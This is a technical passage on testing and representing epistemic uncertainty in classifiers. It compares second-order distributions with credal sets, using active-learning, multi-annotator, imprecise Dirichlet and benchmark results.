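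Grünefeld and colleagues object more fundamentally to the test's assumption that inputs far from the training data should have high epistemic uncertainty. In a Bayesian model, this uncertainty depends on which hypotheses are still plausible. If the learner considers only straight boundaries between two classes, all the plausible boundaries may agree about a very distant point. A correct posterior would then have little epistemic uncertainty there and would fail the test. The energy-based method described earlier, by contrast, can pass without representing a distribution over θ.

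The test checks only the ranking of inputs, not the absolute width of Q, so it is mainly useful to someone who wants to detect unusual inputs and has test images similar to those the detector will be used on.

### Choosing examples to label

Active learning seems the most natural use of epistemic uncertainty. Hofman and colleagues tested it on a dataset of handwritten letters described by numerical features, a synthetic dataset with five classes, and CIFAR10. In each round, the classifier chose a batch of examples, received their labels and trained again. The score was the classifier's average accuracy over the rounds.

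| Classifier and selection rule | Letters | Synthetic data | CIFAR10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network, random | 0.934 | 0.875 | 0.794 |
| Single network, smallest margin | 0.959 | 0.890 | 0.815 |
| Deep ensemble, epistemic | 0.960 | 0.783 | 0.843 |
| Deep ensemble, total | 0.959 | 0.857 | 0.843 |
| Monte Carlo dropout, epistemic | 0.962 | 0.655 | 0.817 |
| Monte Carlo dropout, total | 0.963 | 0.822 | 0.817 |

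The smallest-margin rule picks the examples whose two most probable classes are closest in probability, so it needs only an ordinary probability vector. Total uncertainty generally did at least as well as epistemic uncertainty, and much better on the synthetic data. In one exception, a network with a Bayesian last layer scored 0.818 on the synthetic data with epistemic uncertainty and 0.779 with total uncertainty.

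On the synthetic data, choosing examples by the ensemble's epistemic uncertainty was much worse than choosing them at random for a single network. Hofman and colleagues suggest that aleatoric uncertainty is high near the boundaries between classes, where labels are useful. They also point out that the quality of the uncertainty estimate limits how well a selection rule can work. Another possible reason is that each batch contains the highest-scoring examples, which may be nearly identical.

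The ensemble's lead on CIFAR10 comes mostly from being a better classifier. Even with randomly chosen examples, it performed about as well as the single network did with the smallest-margin rule. A fair test of Q therefore compares selection rules, including random selection, on the same classifier. A good result would still show only that Q is useful for choosing examples with that classifier and dataset, not that Q's width is right.

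### Data with many annotators

Several datasets have enough votes per item to estimate θ. CIFAR10 has 51 votes per image, and the *probly* package includes microscope images of collagen fibres in mouse bone, with about 15 votes each, and MRI scans graded for quality. Hofman and colleagues also use such data to test how often a credal set contains the observed vote shares.

The total variation distance between an ensemble's mean prediction and the vote shares averaged 0.22 for the bone pictures and 0.17 for the MRI scans. This distance is the amount of probability that would have to move between classes to make the two equal. Part of it comes from noise in the votes. With 15 votes on two equally likely classes, even a perfect prediction would differ from the observed share by about 0.10 on average.

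The same noise can distort a test of the width. If θ is ½ for every input in a group, the shares from 15 votes still have a standard deviation of 0.13, so comparing Q directly with the shares would make a correct, narrow Q look too narrow. Counting the pairs of votes that agree avoids this bias.

Many votes also make it possible to score a single prediction. The method is to calculate the probability that Q gives to the whole set of votes and take its logarithm. For 20 votes in two classes, the probabilities under the three distributions with mean ½ are:

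| Q | 10 positive votes | 19 positive votes | 20 positive votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| All mass at ½ | 0.18 | 0.00002 | 0.000001 |
| Uniform on [0, 1] | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Half at 0, half at 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

Ten positive votes favour the narrow Q over the uniform one by a factor of about 4, while 19 positive votes favour the uniform Q by a factor of about 2,500. Averaged over many inputs, this score rewards a suitable width. It also rewards more informative predictions, which calibration does not. The votes have to be scored together, because averaging separate scores for each vote would bring back the problem with single labels.

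Ciosek and colleagues tested their correction on 300 items about the weather, each with 20 workers' judgments of its sentiment. The task was to find items on which two new workers would disagree. When 5% of the items could be audited, the second-order correction found 46 disagreements per 100 audited items, compared with 31 for a correction of the mean alone and the 50 that perfect knowledge would have found. The workers' judgments were real, but Ciosek and colleagues constructed the predictor's outputs so that the mean and the uncertainty score were useful only in combination. The result therefore shows that the correction works when the predictor's outputs contain the necessary information, but not how often the outputs of real classifiers do.

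In all these tests, θ is a share of annotators' votes, and Hofman and colleagues explicitly treat the annotation process as part of what the classifier must predict. This is suitable for sentiment, but less so for a scan where a biopsy could settle the diagnosis. Doctors might split evenly over whether a tumour is malignant when it certainly is. A classifier that matched their votes would be well calibrated to the doctors' opinions, but it would give the correct diagnosis a probability of only one half.

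### An order for the tests

It makes sense to start with tests that use existing labels, because a failure there can make the later ones unnecessary.

1. Score the mean prediction on held-out labels with a strictly proper loss. Then compare the mean with the share of each class, separately for inputs with a narrow Q and inputs with a wide one. If the mean is wrong, its errors will distort everything calculated from Q.
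2. Train the classifier on a quarter of the data and then on all of it. Q should usually become narrower for familiar inputs. If training is cheap and fresh data are available, the reference distribution of Jürgens and colleagues gives a more exact comparison.
3. Collect independent second labels for a random sample of inputs, group the inputs by their predicted mean and variance, and compare the predicted and actual rates of agreement. This is the first test in the list that can detect a wrong variance directly from labels.
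4. If the variances are wrong, correct them with some of the pairs and repeat the test on the others.
5. Try the intended task, with a single network and, for active learning, random selection as baselines. Choose the uncertainty measure beforehand, since trying several and reporting the best would exaggerate the benefit.

The third step can require many labels when Q is narrow. For predictions near ½, the standard error of a variance estimated from n pairs is about 0.25/√n. Distinguishing a standard deviation of 0.05 from zero at two standard errors would take about 40,000 pairs, or 80,000 labels. About 30 images with 51 votes each could give similar precision with some 1,600 labels, because 51 votes on one image form 1,275 pairs. But so few images may not represent the whole group, so a few hundred images with 10 or 20 votes each would be safer.

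## Choosing between a distribution and a set of probability vectors

Every method so far represents what a learner does not know with a distribution Q over the class probabilities θ. Q assigns a weight to each candidate θ, and critics object that an ignorant learner has no basis for those weights. They propose keeping an unweighted set of candidates instead.

### The objection that a uniform distribution is not ignorance

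Hüllermeier and Waegeman cite Ronald Fisher, who called not knowing the chances of some events and knowing them to be equal "two quite different states of knowledge". A second-order distribution can represent the first state with a uniform Q and the second with a point mass at equal probabilities. But a uniform Q is itself a definite belief about θ, so the same objection applies to it. With two classes, it implies a ⅔ chance that two labels for the same input agree, and somebody who knew nothing about θ would have no reason to prefer ⅔ to 0.55 or 0.9.

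A uniform Q also depends on how one describes the problem. The earlier example of θ and θ² showed this for a change of scale, and merging classes has a similar effect. CIFAR10 has six classes of animals and four of vehicles. Merging classes adds their Dirichlet parameters, so a uniform distribution over the ten class probabilities becomes Beta(6, 4) for the probability of "animal". That distribution has a mean of 0.6 and gives a 75% chance that "animal" is more probable than "vehicle". A uniform distribution over the probabilities of just the two merged classes would have a mean of 0.5 and give a 50% chance.

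Hüllermeier and Waegeman attribute the difficulty to the fixed total mass of a distribution. Giving one candidate more probability takes some from the rest, whereas adding a candidate to a set doesn't affect the others.

### The Bayesian reply

A Bayesian can accept all of this and reply that a prior doesn't have to represent ignorance. It represents what somebody believes, and people who classify photographs already know something about them. If animals and vehicles seem equally likely, one can give each of the six animal classes a parameter of ⅙ and each of the four vehicle classes ¼. The prior on the probability of "animal" is then uniform, although the prior over the ten classes is not. On this view, the example shows that "uniform" does not mean "ignorant", but it does not show that distributions are unsuitable.

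Someone unsure which prior to use can put a distribution over priors and learn from other inputs which ones fit. With enough labels, the choice of prior hardly matters. Making a decision also requires some way of weighing the possibilities.

The reply is convincing when there are many labels or when many similar inputs can inform the prior. It is weaker when the problem is new and there are only a few labels, because the user must then choose a prior and cannot tell from Q how much of the answer comes from that choice.

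### Credal sets

The philosopher Isaac Levi argued that a rational person may keep every probability distribution that the evidence does not rule out, instead of settling on one. Caprio and colleagues use Levi's 1980 definition of a credal set, a nonempty set of distributions that is closed (it includes its boundary) and convex (it includes every average of its members). A credal set is an interval for θ when there are two classes and a region of the triangle when there are three.

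An event's lower and upper probabilities are the lowest and highest probabilities that members of the set give it. The statistician Peter Walley interpreted them as prices. Suppose a ticket pays a dollar if the next label is positive, and that event's lower and upper probabilities are 0.5 and 0.83. Someone with these probabilities will buy the ticket for less than 50 cents and sell it for more than 83 cents, but is not committed to either at prices in between. A Bayesian with a mean probability of 0.67 would buy at any price below 67 cents and sell at any price above it.

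To learn from data, one starts with a set of priors and applies Bayes' rule to each. This gives a set of posteriors, and every quantity a Bayesian would calculate from a single posterior becomes a range.

### The imprecise Dirichlet model

Walley's imprecise Dirichlet model applies this idea to class counts. It fixes the total concentration of the prior at a number s but leaves open how to divide s among the classes. The ordinary update adds n_k observed labels to the prior parameter of class k. That parameter can be anything from 0 to s, so after n labels

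n_k/(n + s) ≤ P(next label is k) ≤ (n_k + s)/(n + s)

The next table uses s = 2 and adds the standard deviation of θ under a uniform prior for comparison.

| Positive labels | Lower probability | Upper probability | Width | Standard deviation of θ, uniform prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None seen | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.29 |
| 3 out of 4 | 3/6 = 0.50 | 5/6 = 0.83 | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| 300 out of 400 | 300/402 = 0.746 | 302/402 = 0.751 | 0.005 | 0.02 |

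The bounds do not depend on the number of classes. For the photograph with 34 votes for "cat" and 17 for "dog", the probability of "cat" is between 34/53 and 36/53, or 0.64 and 0.68, whether there are ten classes or only "cat" and "other". A uniform prior gives 0.57 with ten classes and 0.66 with two.

The interval is a range for the mean prediction, not for θ, and it shows only how much that prediction depends on the prior. Like the gap between the predictions under the uniform and Jeffreys priors, it shrinks faster than the uncertainty about θ as labels accumulate. After 400 labels, the interval is about a quarter of a standard deviation wide, so the true θ probably lies outside it.

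Statements about θ require the whole set of posteriors. After three positives in four observations, these range from Beta(3, 3) to Beta(5, 1), and the probability that θ is above ½ ranges from 0.50 to 0.97. The uniform prior gives 0.81.

The model also depends on assumptions. The user chooses s, and s = 1 would narrow the interval after four labels to between 0.6 and 0.8. The model also restricts the probabilities for pairs of labels. If the prior mean is m, the chance that two labels agree is 1 − (4/3)m(1 − m) when s = 2, which is never below ⅔. Before any data are seen, the model therefore leaves the probability of a single label unrestricted but excludes the case where θ is known to be ½.

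### Why complete ignorance prevents learning

Including every possible prior would remove that claim, but it would also make learning impossible. Hüllermeier and Waegeman report this argument from Daniel Lassiter, who prefers hierarchical Bayesian models to sets. For any sample, the set of all priors contains some too extreme for that sample to overcome. For example, after 300 positives in 400, the prior Beta(1, 1,000,000) still puts the probability of a positive label at about 0.0003. Other priors are just as extreme in the opposite direction, so the interval stays at 0 to 1 however much data arrives.

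Learning requires excluding some priors, and the choice of which to exclude is somewhat arbitrary. This considerably weakens the case for sets, since their main attraction was avoiding arbitrary choices. The imprecise Dirichlet model still has an advantage, because a single number, s, controls how much it assumes, and the effect of that assumption is visible in the answer.

### Two readings of the same ensemble

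An ensemble gives a list of probability vectors, which one can treat as equally weighted samples from Q or as the corners of a credal set. Suppose three networks give these predictions:

| | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Network B | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Network C | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Mean | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Range | 0.2–0.7 | 0.1–0.3 | 0.1–0.7 |

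Under the first reading, the mean prediction gives class 1 the highest probability. Under the second, the set is the convex hull of the three predictions, which is the triangle with those predictions as its corners. A common decision rule removes a class if another is more probable under every member of the set. Class 1 is more probable than class 2 in all three predictions, and therefore in every weighted average of them, so the rule removes class 2. Classes 1 and 3 are each the most probable class somewhere in the triangle, so both remain.

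Many methods store only the range of probabilities for each class, which is simpler but gives a larger set. For example, the vector (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) lies within all three ranges, although no average of the networks' predictions produces it. Because this vector makes class 2 more probable than class 1, the rule then keeps all three classes.

Treating the predictions as samples from a distribution preserves how often each one occurs. If 98 of 100 networks give a class a probability of 0.9 and two give it 0.1, the standard deviation is 0.11. If the networks are evenly split, it is 0.4. The credal set runs from 0.1 to 0.9 in both cases. Adding networks can widen the set but never narrow it, so two sets are comparable only if they come from ensembles of similar size.

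Whether discarding the frequencies is a loss depends on what they represent. In a deep ensemble, how often training reaches a solution need not match that solution's posterior probability. A set does not rely on these frequencies, but it gives a single badly trained network as much influence as all the others together.

Making the set convex also discards information, although this makes no difference for a single label. If one network gives θ = 0 and another θ = 1, both imply that two labels for the same input must agree. Their convex hull also contains θ = ½, for which the labels agree only half the time.

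### A comparison using the same networks

Most comparisons of distributions with sets use different networks for each, so one representation may do better only because its network is more accurate. In *Set-based v.s. Distribution-based Representations of Epistemic Uncertainty*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) avoided this by building both representations from the same predictions. For each input, they formed a uniform distribution over the predictions and a credal set from the range of predicted probabilities for each class.

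The experiments used six kinds of predictor: variational inference, Monte Carlo dropout, deep ensembles and three types of ensemble that need less computation. Each supplied four to ten predictions per input and was trained ten times on each dataset. The datasets included photographs of ships, microscope images of tissue from five Dutch medical centres, and CIFAR10.

They measured the epistemic uncertainty of each representation in three ways. For the distribution, these were mutual information, the label-wise variance and the Wasserstein distance, all described earlier. For the set, they were:

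- the entropy gap, which is the highest entropy in the set minus the lowest
- the generalised Hartley measure, which extends the logarithm of the number of possible classes to credal sets
- maximum mean imprecision, which is the largest difference between the upper and lower probability of any group of classes.

The table gives averages over the six predictors. The first column of scores gives accuracy on CIFAR10, averaged over all rates of abstention. The other columns give detection scores for networks trained on CIFAR10 or on ships, and guessing would score 0.5.

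| Measure | Representation | CIFAR10, abstaining | House numbers | Clothing | Corrupted ships |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | Distribution | 0.981 | 0.766 | 0.864 | 0.825 |
| Label-wise variance | Distribution | 0.982 | 0.769 | 0.847 | 0.830 |
| Wasserstein distance | Distribution | 0.982 | 0.817 | 0.873 | 0.851 |
| Entropy gap | Set | 0.976 | 0.780 | 0.874 | 0.793 |
| Generalised Hartley | Set | 0.982 | 0.830 | 0.880 | 0.856 |
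| Maximum mean imprecision | Set | 0.982 | 0.804 | 0.863 | 0.846 |

Neither representation was consistently better. In paired statistical tests, the Wasserstein distance worked best for deciding when to abstain, and the generalised Hartley measure worked best for detecting unfamiliar images. On the house-number images, the Hartley measure beat each of the other five measures with all six predictors.

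The choice of measure mattered more than the choice of representation. On the house numbers, the best measure for each representation scored about 0.05 higher than the worst, while the best set measure scored only 0.013 higher than the best distribution measure. The abstention results are less informative, because Wang and colleagues ranked images by epistemic uncertainty, but the expected error depends on total uncertainty.

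These results also suggest that the credal wrapper's lead over the deep ensemble in the *probly* benchmark may come partly from the choice of measure, since the wrapper used the entropy gap and the ensemble used mutual information. Wang and colleagues found the entropy gap better than mutual information in both tests with CIFAR10 but worse in both tests with ships.

The experiment cannot fully separate the effect of the representation from that of the measure, since no measure applied to both representations. The small number of predictions may also favour sets. With two classes, the generalised Hartley measure is the highest prediction minus the lowest, which is a reasonable summary of five predictions but would depend heavily on outliers if there were 500.

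### Disputed measures of a set's size

With two classes, the entropy gap can differ greatly from the width of the interval, which seems the natural measure of epistemic uncertainty. The intervals from 0.4 to 0.6 and from 0 to 0.2 are equally wide but have entropy gaps of 0.03 and 0.72 bits. The intervals from 0 to ½ and from 0 to 1 both have a gap of 1 bit, although the second is twice as wide. Wang and colleagues give this insensitivity to the set's shape as one reason for the entropy gap's poor results.

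How to split total uncertainty into epistemic and aleatoric parts is also contentious. Hüllermeier and Waegeman describe two methods that both take the highest entropy in the set as the total. One uses the Hartley measure for the epistemic part and treats the remainder as aleatoric. The other uses the difference between the highest and lowest entropy for the epistemic part, which leaves the lowest entropy as the aleatoric part. For the interval from 0.4 to 0.6, total uncertainty is 1 bit, of which the epistemic part is 0.2 bits under the first method and 0.03 bits under the second.

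With more classes, the Hartley measure divides a total mass of one among groups of classes. Each group receives the lower probability of the group minus the mass already given to smaller groups within it. Multiplying each group's mass by the base-2 logarithm of its size and adding the results gives the measure. For the class ranges of the three networks above, the masses are:

| Group | Mass | Log₂ of size | Contribution |
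|---|---|---|---|
| Single classes | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Classes 1 and 3 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.40 |
| Classes 2 and 3 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.10 |
| All three | 0.1 | 1.58 | 0.16 |

The measure is 0.66 bits, and most of it comes from the difficulty of telling class 1 from class 3. The drawback is that K classes have 2^K groups. Ten classes have 1,024 groups, but ImageNet's 1,000 classes have about 10³⁰¹. Maximum mean imprecision is a newer alternative, and computing its upper bound takes time proportional only to the number of classes.

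### Credal versions of evidential classification

Caprio and colleagues combine credal sets with evidential networks. Their first method, CDEC, trains several posterior networks with different activation functions, the nonlinear steps between layers. Each network outputs a Dirichlet distribution, and the credal set is the convex hull of the means of these distributions.

CDEC then either abstains or returns a group of classes that contains the correct label with at least a chosen probability under every member of the set. If the three predictions above came from CDEC, classes 1 and 3 together would have probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9, so CDEC could return them at a level of 70% but not at 80%.

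CDEC uses only the mean of each Dirichlet distribution and discards its total concentration. This avoids relying on a width that evidential training may not have learned properly, but it can also remove a useful warning. If every network outputs a flat Dirichlet distribution for an unfamiliar image, all the means are at the centre of the simplex. The credal set is then a single point with no epistemic uncertainty, just as it would be if the networks were confident that all classes were equally likely.

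The second method, IDEC, needs only one evidential network to make predictions. It allows the predicted class probabilities to vary by an amount d, which the user sets by comparing IDEC's results on separate data with those of a credal model that requires more computation. This limits how much IDEC can underestimate, on average, the risk that the credal model assigns to a decision. The guarantee does not protect against the credal model's own mistakes. In tests on handwritten digits, both methods had competitive accuracy and computed class probabilities with less computation than a credal Bayesian network, but matching the credal model more closely could require IDEC to return larger groups of classes.

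### Coverage and set size

A credal set should contain the true θ, and one can check this on data with many annotators by treating the vote shares as θ. Coverage is the share of inputs for which the set contains θ. It is a poor target alone because the whole simplex always has 100% coverage, so Hofman and colleagues also report efficiency, which is one minus the average width of the classes' probability ranges.

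Ten networks were trained for each of three methods. Credal ensembling takes the convex hull of the networks' predictions, and the credal wrapper takes the range of predicted probabilities for each class. The relative-likelihood method pushes networks towards different classes at the start and stops training them at different levels of fit. For all three methods, the coverage in the table is computed from the range for each class.

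| Data | Method | Coverage | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| MRI scans | Credal ensembling | 0.27 | 0.87 |
| MRI scans | Credal wrapper | 0.23 | 0.87 |
| MRI scans | Relative likelihood | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| Mouse bone | Credal ensembling | 0.04 | 0.88 |
| Mouse bone | Credal wrapper | 0.03 | 0.86 |
| Mouse bone | Relative likelihood | 0.05 | 0.84 |
| Synthetic shapes | Credal ensembling | 0.31 | 0.88 |
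| Synthetic shapes | Credal wrapper | 0.30 | 0.88 |
| Synthetic shapes | Relative likelihood | 0.08 | 0.91 |

On the MRI scans, the relative-likelihood method reached 83% coverage, but its ranges averaged 0.67 wide and so constrain θ very little. On the synthetic shapes, it had the narrowest sets and the lowest coverage, so its width on one dataset does not reliably predict its width on another. The MRI result also comes from only about 60 test images.

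Noise in the vote shares causes part of the poor coverage. With 15 votes on two equally likely classes, a range of width 0.12 centred on ½ would contain the observed share only about 39% of the time. Unanimous votes are also hard to cover. Hofman and colleagues allow a tolerance of only 0.005, so at least one network must give the chosen class a probability of at least 0.995. But coverage of 3 to 5% is so low that the sets are probably also too narrow or in the wrong place.

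The range between the lowest and highest of ten predictions has no stated level of coverage, but conformal calibration can supply one. It measures the distance between predicted and observed class probabilities on held-out inputs with many votes, and finds a radius large enough for, say, 90% of them. The credal set for a new input is every probability vector within that radius of its prediction. This gives the desired coverage on average if new inputs resemble the held-out ones. However, the radius is the same for every input, so the size of the set hardly helps to identify the inputs whose class probabilities are most uncertain.

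### The cost of indecision

A set of probability vectors can fail to single out one act when the user needs one. The user can choose the act with the best worst case across the set, but this gives extreme members great influence. The user can also reduce the set to a single vector. The credal wrapper does this by starting from the lower probability of each class and moving every class the same fraction of the way to its upper probability, with the fraction chosen so that the probabilities sum to one. For the three networks above, this gives about (0.43, 0.19, 0.38), which can be used as an ordinary prediction.

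If a classifier may return several classes, its evaluation needs a rule for how much credit to give a set that contains the correct one. Hüllermeier and Waegeman describe scores that give full credit for a single correct class and less for a larger set that contains it. Half credit for a pair containing the correct class is what guessing between the two would earn on average. Common alternatives give such a pair 0.65 or 0.8, which rewards caution. The choice should depend on how the answer will be used, since a doctor can use a list of two diagnoses but an automatic sorting machine needs a single class.

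### Which to use

A distribution is the better choice when the user has to compare costs with expected benefits, for example in deciding whether another label is worth $10. A set doesn't determine an expected benefit because it gives no weights to its vectors. A distribution also makes more specific predictions that data can contradict, such as how often two labels should agree. These advantages depend on having a credible prior or enough labels to check the width of Q.

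A set is more useful when labels are few, the prior is disputed and the user can defer a decision. Repeating a Bayesian analysis with a set of priors is also a good way to check whether the decision depends on the prior. Suppose treatment is the best choice when the probability of a disease exceeds 5%. If three of four similar patients had the disease, the imprecise Dirichlet model gives a range of 50% to 83%, so treatment is the best choice under every prior in the set. If none of the four had it, the range is 0% to 33%. Treatment is then the best choice under a uniform prior, which gives 17%, but not under a prior of the same weight with a mean of 1%, which gives 0.3%. In that case, another test would be more useful than an argument about the prior.
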